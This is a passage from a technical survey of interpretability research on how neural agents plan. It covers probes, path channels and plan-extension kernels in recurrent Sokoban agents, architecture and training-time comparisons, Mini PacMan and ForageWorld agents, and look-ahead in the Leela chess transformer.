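Bush and colleagues then decoded the map after every tick, which is one pass through the agent's three layers. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked access to another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and the agent then redirected one of them. Routes appeared even in levels from which the researchers had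 removed the agent, though in some of these levels the plan later faded.

These are hand-picked examples from hand-built levels, but two measurements support them. First, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans predicted what the agent later did steadily better over the 15 extra ticks that five thinking steps provide. The second measurement used levels where a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, but pushing it onto that target cuts off another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, and one, two and then three steps as the corridor lengthened to 14 squares. This would be expected if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move. There is no obvious reason why a heuristic that recognised blocked corridors immediately would need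 more time for longer ones.

### Redrawing the arrows

A map could still be a by-product that has no effect on the agent's behavior. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent choose the long one. In one set the agent had to choose a path for itself, and in the other a path for a box. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and mirrored them to make 200. At each step they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

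| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same edit, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which were about the same size as the real ones, worked surprisingly often, but their results varied widely from one random probe to the next. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the short route in any way. The evidence is strongest at layer 3 and weakest for box routes at layer 1.

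Bush and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the edit should help, on 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. They could make it solve these levels by adding the arrow that thinking would eventually have produced, either "the agent will step into the corridor" or "the box will go sideways". At layer 2, adding the agent arrow worked very well, while adding the box arrow did no better than adding random vectors. At layer 3, the box arrow was more effective. The researchers suggest that the agent checks its plans for conflicts at layer 2 or just after it, and then updates the box's route.

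On ordinary hard levels, the results were more mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time, while editing the agent's own direction did so only 7.1% of the time. The box figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, as long as the push did not obviously ruin the level. Bush and colleagues had found the reverse order, with edits to the agent's own path working best. The choice of levels probably explains much of this difference. An agent walking towards a distant group of boxes has to rely on its own planned path, while an agent pushing a box mostly follows the plan for the box.

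### From probes to path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the agent from 2024 and found that they could read its plan without any probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square, so the agent's state consists of 96 maps of the board. The team inspected all of them. In 20 channels, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box off that square in one particular direction, which is fixed for the channel. Ten channels do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark the positions of targets and sometimes boxes or the agent, eight carry the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning. (Some of the maps use negative numbers for "yes" or sit a square or two away from the true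 position, which the team corrected for.)

Each direction has several channels, partly because plans have different time horizons. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first goes right and the second later goes down, the short-term "right" channel is active at that square and blocks the short-term "down" channel. The long-term "down" channel holds the second push in the meantime. Once the first box has passed, the blocking stops and the plan for the second box moves into the short-term "down" channel.

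The plan also has to survive from one tick to the next. A ConvLSTM layer computes its output *h* from four sets of values called gates:

*h* = *o* · tanh(*f* · *c* + *i* · *j*),

where *c* is the layer's stored memory from the previous tick. Each of the gates *i*, *j*, *f* and *o* comes from small filters, or kernels, that read the encoded board, the output of the layer before, and the layer's own previous output. In most networks of this kind, *c* does much of the remembering. Here, when Taufeeque and colleagues fixed *c* at its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by only about 21%. Fixing *f* cost less than 3%, while fixing any one of *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* left the agent unable to solve a single level. The plan therefore passes from tick to tick mainly through *h*, and the kernels that connect one *h* to the next should contain the rule for building it.

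### How a route grows, stops and retreats

The first arrows come directly from the picture of the board. Two convolutional layers encode the picture with no nonlinear step between them, so the team could multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get one nine-square-wide kernel from the coloured pixels to each path channel. These kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent. They activate a few squares near a box in the direction that the channel stands for, and squares near a target on the side from which a box would have to arrive. This step marks short segments of possible routes at the boxes and the targets.

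Plan extension kernels then lengthen the stubs. If the "right" channel is active at a square, a push from there would move the box one square to the right, where another push to the right might follow. The forward kernel therefore adds activation one square to the right in the same channel. The backward kernel adds it one square to the left, because an earlier push to the right could have brought the box to the current square. Turn kernels connect different channels. For example, a push down moves the box to the square below, so activation in "down" can start activation in "right" there. The forward and backward kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

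A simplified rule for the "right" channel *R*, which leaves out the gates and merges the many channels for each direction, looks like this:

new *R*(*x*,*y*) ≈ squash[ *s*·*R*(*x*,*y*) + *a*·*R*(*x*−1,*y*) + *a*·*R*(*x*+1,*y*) + *b*·*D*(*x*,*y*−1) + *b*·*D*(*x*+1,*y*) − *w*·*D*(*x*,*y*) + *E*(*x*,*y*) ].

*D* is the "down" channel, *x* counts squares to the right and *y* counts squares downwards. "Squash" is a function that keeps the result within bounds. The term with *s* maintains existing activation, the terms with *a* extend a straight route forward and backward, and the smaller terms with *b* add turns. *E* combines the agent's information about the board at that square, and *w* makes the two directions compete.

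By itself, this rule would extend routes through walls and past targets. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a finished route to the right and found that the extension kernels also make positive contributions at the squares of the box and the target. Negative contributions from the encoder and from the channels that mark targets cancel these out. Walls also produce negative values, so the agent has a partial model of which moves are possible, without being given one.

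The same kernels can also erase a route. If a route to the right runs into a wall, *R* becomes negative at the wall square. The backward kernel carries that negative value left one square at a time, erasing the route from its tip towards its start. If the route has grown backward from a target, the forward kernel spreads the negative value instead.

The researchers traced one case of backtracking on a 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight instead of turning, because the kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative activation spread back along this failed branch and weakened it at the junction. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the agent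 did not backtrack and planned a route straight through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse beside a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive saved that part of the plan in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values also serve other purposes in short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

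### One box with two equally good routes

The competition is easiest to see in a level where the target is below and to the right of a box, and the agent can push the box either down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are the same length, so neither is better.

At the second tick of the first step, both routes are already faintly visible, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen the route segments that start at the box and at the target, and the turn kernels extend them around corners. Signals from the target and from obstacles keep the segments from overshooting. Meanwhile, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other wherever they are active on the same square. The "down" and "right" channels therefore compete on the box's square, which the box can leave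 in only one direction.

A small difference is enough to decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tick multiplies a channel's activation by 1.5 and subtracts half of the competing channel's activation. If "down" starts at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, they reach 0.52 and 0.48 after one tick, 0.54 and 0.46 after two, and 0.82 and 0.18 after five. One tick later, "right" is below zero. In the real agent, the tie breaks because "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. The choice at the box's square is clear by the last tick of the second step, four ticks after both routes were visible. The extension kernels then spread the effect of this choice along the routes, so that the chosen route becomes stable and the other fades.

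Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in the competition, so the agent can keep a plan for later that conflicts with its next push.

The network then turns the route into a move. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one of the channels for the agent's own path copies the "down" plan for boxes, shifted one square up. The agent's path channels also have their own extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the box. Four channels extract the planned direction at the agent's square, another four copy it across the whole board, and the final layers use it to select the action. After the move, the encoder receives the new positions of the agent and box and cancels the arrow that the agent just followed.

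### How well the account holds up

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing them should lower the solve rate far more than erasing the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the previous values of chosen channels to zero at each step. The agent could still recompute those channels from the current picture, so only the information carried over from earlier steps was lost. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. To control for group size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more even when the groups are the same size, but the 10.5% drop shows that the other channels also carry useful information from step to step.

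They also edited channels across 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case figures for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
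| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, through a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, since those channels sit just before the output. For box routes, the channels' success rate is less than four points above the probe's, and the error ranges overlap. The clear gain is for the agent's own path, where the success rate more than doubles. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each edit along a probe's direction was wasted on those channels.

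The agent was trained on 10×10 boards, including the surrounding wall, and then tested on much larger ones. In 2024 the team had already found that it could solve long zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. The path channels offer an explanation. On large boards, their activation decays as a route gets longer, and the plan fades out after 10 to 15 squares, so extra thinking steps don't help the agent complete longer routes.

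Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 made the signal travel further. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead-end branch, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. On boards this large, a small probe has to replace the agent's final layers, which accept only the original dimensions. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results report the 40×40 solution at 1.2 and show that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and cannot retreat from a wrong path.

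This successful prediction is good evidence because a diagnosis of why the agent fails led to a repair, but it doesn't quite test the extension kernels alone. The team scaled all the kernels that feed one hidden state into the next, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. Something outside the labelled mechanism therefore seems to help maintain long routes.

The tidy extension kernels are averages over many individual kernels, most of which depart from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or include an extra square or two. A simple model that predicts each channel's activations from the board and the agent's future moves reached a correlation of about 66% for the box channels and 48% for the channels that combine directions. The team regards these figures as lower bounds, because the model can't represent half-formed or rejected plans. They also found the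 main structures in four more agents with different random seeds, so the structures are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, working on a second, and then returning to the first, but nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle by a single square can change which plan the agent chooses, for no good reason the researchers could see. It is also unclear how the agent comes to pace when its plan is poor, since a probe for whether it was pacing hardly worked. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they warn that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, may have learned something different.

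### Search, or a rule that spreads?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the agent searches, because they had not found two plans active at once or a stored value for each plan. They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines positions one at a time, starting with the most promising. The number of positions A* examined on a level did not predict how much thinking the agent needed.

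The later work answers the first objection, because the path channels do hold two competing routes for a few ticks. The comparison with A* is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because a convolution extends every route on the board at once. The agent's thinking time should therefore depend on the length of the routes rather than on how many positions a one-at-a-time search would visit. The levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions, and the same pattern appears in Bush and colleagues' corridors.

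It is less clear whether the agent estimates value. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that activation in the path channels works somewhat like an estimate of how good a move is. Targets add positive activation to a route, obstacles add negative activation, and the agent takes the direction with the stronger activation. The researchers call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. But they showed that the activations don't measure the length of a route. In one experiment they started the agent with two partly drawn routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one because it connected with the higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter. It prefers whichever route connects first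 and most strongly. In normal play that is usually the shorter one, since all routes start growing at the same time.

The DRC seems to plan by a local spreading rule, in which each square reacts to its neighbours and no part of the network considers a route as a whole. Such a rule can still carry out a search. Breadth-first search, which the forward-searching maze network used, spreads in the same way, and it doesn't need to score each path separately because the first path to reach the goal is the shortest. The DRC's rule also extends paths from both ends, favours straight lines, and withdraws from dead ends. For the route of a single box, it is reasonable to call this a bidirectional search with a crude method of evaluation.

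The case is much weaker for a whole level. The hard part of Sokoban is deciding which box goes to which target and in what order, and the known kernels don't obviously do that. Bush and colleagues' examples of boxes switching targets suggest the agent can resolve some conflicts between boxes over targets. But in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target. Nobody has found a circuit that represents two complete solutions to a level and selects one.

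## What changes with depth, recurrence, seed and training time

The detailed account of path channels and extension kernels covers only one architecture, the DRC(3,3), playing Sokoban. A transformer differs from it in so many ways that if the two planned differently, it would be hard to tell why. Smaller changes are easier to interpret. Researchers have trained Sokoban agents that divide their computation differently between layers and ticks, have no memory, or start from other random seeds. They have also examined agents partway through training and on other tasks.

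### Nine layers, divided three ways

A DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times before each move. A DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and a DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. All three apply nine layers in sequence per game step, so comparing them contrasts depth with repetition. Bush and colleagues trained one of each and gave them the same tests.

| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
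| Training steps | 250 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Unseen levels solved | 97.3% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | improved | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Layers that hold the agent's path | all three | its only layer | 8 and 9 |
| Layers that hold box routes | all three | its only layer | 6, 7 and 8 |
| Where edits to the agent's path work best | layer 3 | its only layer | later layers |
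| Where edits to box routes work best | layer 3 | its only layer | layer 6 |

The DRC(3,3) trained two and a half times as long as the others, so its higher solve rate is weak evidence that it has the best balance of depth and recurrence. The DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) trained equally long, but they differ in more than depth. Because each layer has its own weights and memory, the DRC(9,1) has roughly nine times as many recurrent weights as the DRC(1,9), and its memory cells hold 288 numbers per square instead of 32. Taufeeque and colleagues found 59 path channels in the DRC(3,3) they analyzed, more than the 32 channels the DRC(1,9) has in total. The DRC(1,9) may do worse simply because it has less capacity.

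Solve rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per game step, solved 89.4% of ordinary unseen levels. Bush and colleagues' DRC(1,9) solved a smaller share even though it runs its layer nine times per step, so differences in training can outweigh differences in architecture.

The format of the plan varied less between agents than the scores did. In all three agents, a probe could read the planned direction of the agent or a box from the activations at a single square, and adding the neighbouring squares helped little. In the DRC(9,1), though, only some layers clearly represented the plan. Its nine separate layers can perform different functions, all of which a single repeated layer would have to perform.

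In the DRC(9,1), edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although probes decoded those routes slightly more accurately at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent revises its box routes at layer 6, and that later layers compute how the agent should move to carry them out. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone can therefore miss the layer where edits work best.

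Five thinking steps give each of these agents another 45 layer applications. The decoded plans improved during these steps in both the DRC(1,9) and the DRC(9,1), but the DRC(1,9) solved only about eight more levels per thousand. Evidently, a better plan, as measured by a probe, doesn't always lead to a solution. The DRC(9,1) took more game steps than the other two to form a plan. This fits its design, because each of its layers receives its own earlier output only once per game step, while the DRC(1,9) can revise the same activations nine times.

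### How much depth a recurrent agent needs

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, separated depth from size by holding the computation per game step roughly constant. Their agents have *L* layers, each with *E* blocks that work in parallel, and the total work is approximately

*W* ≈ *L* · *E* · *C*(*d*),

where *C*(*d*) is the cost of one block of width *d*. The same budget could pay for 16 layers of one block each or two layers of eight blocks each. The agents resemble DRCs but go through their layers only once per game step. The recurrent versions carry their activations over to the next step, and the non-recurrent versions start afresh.

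With the smallest budget, the best recurrent agent had four layers, while the best non-recurrent agent had eight and still performed much worse. Across three budgets, adding layers stopped improving the recurrent agents at two to four layers, but the non-recurrent agents with the largest budget were still improving at 16. Because the blocks in these agents contain memory mechanisms that may favour the recurrent version, the team repeated the comparison with simpler blocks, where the only architectural difference was an extra connection from the end of one step to the start of the next. The recurrent agents again needed fewer layers.

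Anokhin and colleagues applied Bush and colleagues' probes to a two-layer and a four-layer recurrent agent, and set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted agent moves were correct. At the start of a level, the probes found more of the future moves in the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few game steps. The shallower agent seems to finish its plan while it is already walking, which may explain why the two agents performed almost identically. Planning while walking is often safe in Sokoban because walking to a box can't make the level unsolvable.

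The result makes size a more plausible explanation for the DRC(1,9)'s low score, since shallow agents did well here when their layers were large. It isn't conclusive, because none of these agents repeated its layers within a game step. Anokhin and colleagues also acknowledge that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train with their method. If so, some of the early levelling-off comes from training difficulties rather than from depth being unnecessary.

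### A plan that develops across layers

An agent with no memory can't finish its plan later, so it has to work out each move from the current picture alone, in one pass. Bush and colleagues trained such an agent, a ResNet, for 250 million steps on the same levels and tested it. It has 24 residual blocks, each with two convolutions, and 32 channels throughout. It has no pooling, so it also lacks the DRC's shortcut for sending information across the board.

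The single-square probes also worked on this agent. Their accuracy peaked at about layer 10 for box routes and about layer 16 for the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues infer that the ResNet plans the box routes before the agent's path. The DRC(9,1) has the same order, with box routes appearing two layers before the agent's path. The DRC(3,3) partly shares this order, in that its channels for the agent's path copy the box plan.

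Compare the update rules to see why a plan that improves across layers resembles one that improves across ticks. In simplified form, they are

recurrent agent: *h*(*n*+1) = *F*(*h*(*n*), board)

ResNet: *x*(*l*+1) = *x*(*l*) + *f*ₗ(*x*(*l*)).

The recurrent agent applies the same function *F* at every tick *n*, while the ResNet has a different function *f*ₗ at every layer *l*. If training made all 24 functions the same, the ResNet would be a recurrent network that runs for 24 ticks. Even if the functions differ, a route can grow across layers as it grows across ticks in a DRC, for example if ten consecutive layers each contain a filter that extends the route to the right by one square. The main difference is that the ResNet can't run for longer on a hard level. It also can't reuse a route that it found on the previous move.

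This probably makes it fail some levels. A ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 solved 59.4% of medium levels and 26.2% of hard ones, while their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% and 42.8% without thinking time. The ResNet almost never walked in loops. An agent without memory would never leave a loop, because it sees the same picture and makes the same choice each time it returns to an earlier position.

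Bush and colleagues also edited their ResNet's plan. Edits to both the agent's path and the box routes worked very well at the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers. At those later layers, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to the box routes, as expected if the network had already settled the box routes by then. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four, as they had for the DRC(9,1).

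They suggest that the ResNet forms an initial plan in its first layer and refines it afterwards, so an early edit can shape everything that follows. But squares that the agent never steps on are often walls, so the vector for "never" may partly encode "wall" at a layer so close to the input. Adding it to the short route could then have much the same effect as drawing a wall there, and an agent that relied entirely on heuristics would also take the long way round. Successful edits at the first layer are therefore weaker evidence of planning than successful edits in the middle of the network would be.

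### Does the ResNet search from both ends?

The evidence that the ResNet searches in both directions comes from plans decoded on four levels. Two of the four plans were successful by the tenth layer. In one of these, arrows spread forward from boxes on the lower left and backward from targets on the upper right. At the first layer, this plan also sent two boxes to the same target, and later layers redirected one of them. This looks very much like the DRC(3,3)'s planning.

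But a probe could show the same pattern in a network that doesn't build routes by extending them. Arrows beside boxes and targets are often the easiest to predict, since a box one square from a free target will probably go there. Arrows in the middle of a long route depend on more of the board. If the network computed each arrow separately and the easy ones took fewer layers, the decoded arrows would still appear at both ends first and meet in the middle.

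The DRC(3,3)'s weights rule out this alternative because they contain filters that extend a route forward and backward. For the ResNet, Bush and colleagues report probes, examples and edits, but no analysis of the filters. One could test the alternative in the ResNet by erasing an arrow near a target in an early layer. The arrows further along should fail to appear if the route grows from that end, but should still appear if the network predicts each square independently. The ResNet represents plans the way the DRC does and builds them in roughly the same order, but whether it uses the same search procedure is still uncertain.

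### Four more random seeds

The comparison between seeds is much better controlled, because the architecture, game and training method stay the same. Taufeeque and colleagues had labelled the channels of their main DRC(3,3) by hand, but they automated the labelling to check four more agents. They measured how well each channel's activation at a square predicted a future move by a box or by the agent in each direction, allowing for the shifted positions and reversed signs of some channels.

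Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a channel's activation is higher at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A channel received a label only if its AUC was above 0.95. It counted as short-term if it predicted the next move better than a move 50 steps away, and as long-term if the reverse was true.

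| | Main agent | Range over the four other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Box channels | 31 | 21–28 |
| Agent channels | 7 | 6–8 |
| Short-term channels | 33 | 26–31 |
| Long-term channels | 5 | 2–5 |
| Next-move channels | 7 | 6–8 |

The method is imprecise. On the main agent, it finds 31 box channels, while hand labelling found 20, and its F1 score for identifying box and agent channels is 73.7%. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing seeds than as exact totals. Allowing for this imprecision, the five agents are very similar.

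The team then averaged the filters that connect the labelled channels and found the forward and backward extension kernels in every agent. The winner-takes-all pattern, in which each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others, is slightly less certain. The main text reports it in all four additional agents, but the detailed results attribute it only to "most networks".

These agents satisfy more than weak universality because they share both an algorithm and the kinds of parts that carry it out, even if the "push right" channels are numbered differently in each. This is the best evidence for strong universality among the planning networks, but it covers only one architecture and relies on labels and average weights. The ablations, channel edits and backtracking experiments all concern the main agent, so it is still an assumption that the parts have the same effects in the other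 four.

### When planning appears in training

If an agent uses its plan representation to benefit from extra thinking time, the representation and this ability should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because the correct labels change as the agent's behaviour does. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each checkpoint failed normally but solved when given five thinking steps.

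Probe accuracy and the gain from thinking rose together at all three layers. Checkpoints with inaccurate probes gained little from thinking. Most of the rise in probe accuracy came early in training, though accuracy was still slightly below its final level after 50 million steps.

This correlation is consistent with the planning account. If the agent had benefited fully from thinking time long before it had a readable plan, it would have to have been using the time for something else. But the correlation can't show that the plan causes the benefit. The 50 checkpoints come from a single agent that was getting better at almost everything, so any two skills that improved in the same period would correlate. Some of the rise in probe accuracy may also reflect steadier behaviour, because a beginner that wanders around is hard for a probe to predict whatever its activations contain. The count of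 extra levels, as the team describes it, doesn't subtract levels that the agent solved normally but failed after thinking, so an erratic agent could gain a few by luck.

Bush and colleagues also compared the accuracy of each checkpoint's plan at the first and last of the 15 extra ticks. The checkpoints whose plans improved most during those ticks also solved more levels with thinking time. This links the benefit of thinking time to a change that happens while the agent is thinking, rather than to its general skill. A stronger test would be to prevent the plan from changing during the extra ticks and check whether the benefit disappears.

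Taufeeque and colleagues followed the weights of their own agent instead. They averaged the connections from each short-term box channel to channels for the same direction (*self*) and to channels for other directions (*cross*), and computed

(*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|).

The result was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, then rose quickly to +1 at around 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The paper describes this as the emergence of the full winner-takes-all structure, but the formula mostly measures signs. It gives +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, so 0.01 and −0.01 score the same as 0.5 and −0.2. The connections had the right signs by 19 million steps and continued to grow stronger for the rest of the run.

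In the same agent, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues had reported in 2024. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. They suggest that the agent learned better heuristics for medium levels. Faster planning would also shrink the benefit, since an agent that already solves a level in its normal time gains nothing from more. So a small benefit from thinking time doesn't by itself mean that an agent plans less.

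### The same architecture in another game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan for 250 million steps, exactly as they had for Sokoban. In this game, the agent moves through a 13×13 maze and eats the food on every square while ghosts chase it. For 20 turns after the agent eats a power pill, the ghosts run away and it can eat them too.

Their Sokoban probe could decode little of the agent's path to the end of the episode. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. A single-square probe was enough for this, but predicting the direction of movement as well required the neighbouring squares. The agent may store the squares but not the directions, or it may spread the directions over several squares.

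Sixteen steps doesn't seem to be the agent's real horizon either. The decoded paths often ended at a particular goal, such as a pill or an edible ghost. The agent also changed large parts of its plan more often than in Sokoban and seemed to consider several plans in parallel. This may be because the ghosts in Mini PacMan can ruin a long plan within a few turns, whereas nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so a good plan for the whole level stays good.

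These results are preliminary, and the team chose the 16-step concept because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. Still, the same architecture and training method produced a different kind of plan, which is direct evidence that planning depends on the game as well as the architecture.

### Agents without a grid

All of these agents have activations laid out like the board, which gives them a natural place to represent a route. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent whose memory, a 512-unit GRU, has no spatial layout. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a 96×96 world, and it sees only the 9×11 squares around it.

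In a new world, the agent first explores in loops that start and end near its origin, and later travels fairly directly between food patches it has already found. It tends to return to patches that it visited recently and where it saw more food and met fewer predators. A linear decoder applied to the memory state could predict the agent's position relative to its origin better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and the predictions improved over training.

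Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, but the evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban agents. They had also trained the agent to report its current position, and when they removed this objective, the decoder no longer did better than chance. The objective covers only the current position, so it can't fully explain predictions 100 steps ahead. But if an agent tracks its position and moves in regular patterns, its future position will often be predictable, whether or not the agent represents a route. The researchers also didn't edit the predicted positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, which is the test that made the Sokoban arrows convincing.

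*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a later summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes planning in ForageWorld as an advantage rather than a requirement. Memory is essential, as agents without it did not survive for long. The summary also suggests that whether a network plans may not be a yes-or-no question. If the GRU does plan, it can't extend a route from square to neighbouring square in the same way as the DRC, because its memory is not laid out as a grid.

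## How a chess transformer looks ahead

The Sokoban agents had to discover planning through rewards, while Leela's policy network learned to predict how often a tree search tried each move. Look-ahead inside Leela therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the path channels in the DRC. It can show that a transformer that learns to predict a search's results also represents the future moves those results depend on, but not that a transformer would learn to do this from rewards alone.

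### What the network copies

Sandmann and colleagues give the rule by which the search grows its tree. From each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*T* / (1 + *N*).

*P* is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried that move, and *T* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position. *Q* is the average predicted result after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and *c* controls how widely the search explores.

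In an invented example, *c* is 2 and the search has made 100 tries. A safe move with *P* = 0.6, 80 tries and *Q* = 0.1 scores about 0.25. A sacrifice with *P* = 0.05 has had only four tries, but they led to a forced checkmate, so its *Q* is 0.9 and it scores 1.1. The search keeps returning to the sacrifice, which eventually becomes the most visited move. The policy network had missed this move, but the next network learns from the visit counts to play it without searching. The network in Jenner and colleagues' study learned this way, from searches guided by an earlier network.

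Learning to copy a search is different from learning to play without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that a search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and the network reaches different positions when it plays without it. They avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because ratings depend heavily on the opponents. One similar network is rated 2895 against humans in online blitz but 2299 in a tournament between engines.

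The input vector for each square contains the piece on it and 64 numbers that mark which squares some chess piece could reach from there in one move. Leela therefore receives part of the geometry of chess as input, while the DRC has to learn from pictures what a push does. The original network also receives the seven previous positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play equally well without them, so that they could change a position without having to make up the seven before it.

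### A knight sacrifice, square by square

The team needed positions in which simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both players. They discarded every puzzle in which a small convolutional Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela itself to give each of those moves at least 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle may be computing a different line. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

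Both players' moves are counted, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, Black's king is on h8. When the pawn captures the knight, it opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. The altered board for this puzzle differs at h6, between h4 and the king, where a piece could block the rook.

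When Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, h6 mattered most in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in a late layer. H6 has to matter early because it is the only square where the two inputs differ, and g6 has to matter late because the policy reads the knight's move from there. But nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter in between, and no piece moves there until White's next turn.

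The same order appeared across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching a square with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head seems to carry much of this information from h4 to g6. The team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Zeroing this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the effect was smaller in most. Zeroing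 the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. L12H12 thus moves information from a later move back to the present one.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses the rook heads to compute the effects of a rook moving to h4. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked what those heads send from its landing square to every square except the one it would come from. This let the network represent the third move but not its effects. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. In 60% of these, the log odds fell by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, did little. The network's dependence on these heads for a piece that hasn't moved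 yet is more telling than their existence, which is unsurprising because the input already encodes which squares are one move apart.

The team also trained a probe with the same form as an attention weight. Given the first move's landing square *t*, it scores every square *y* as

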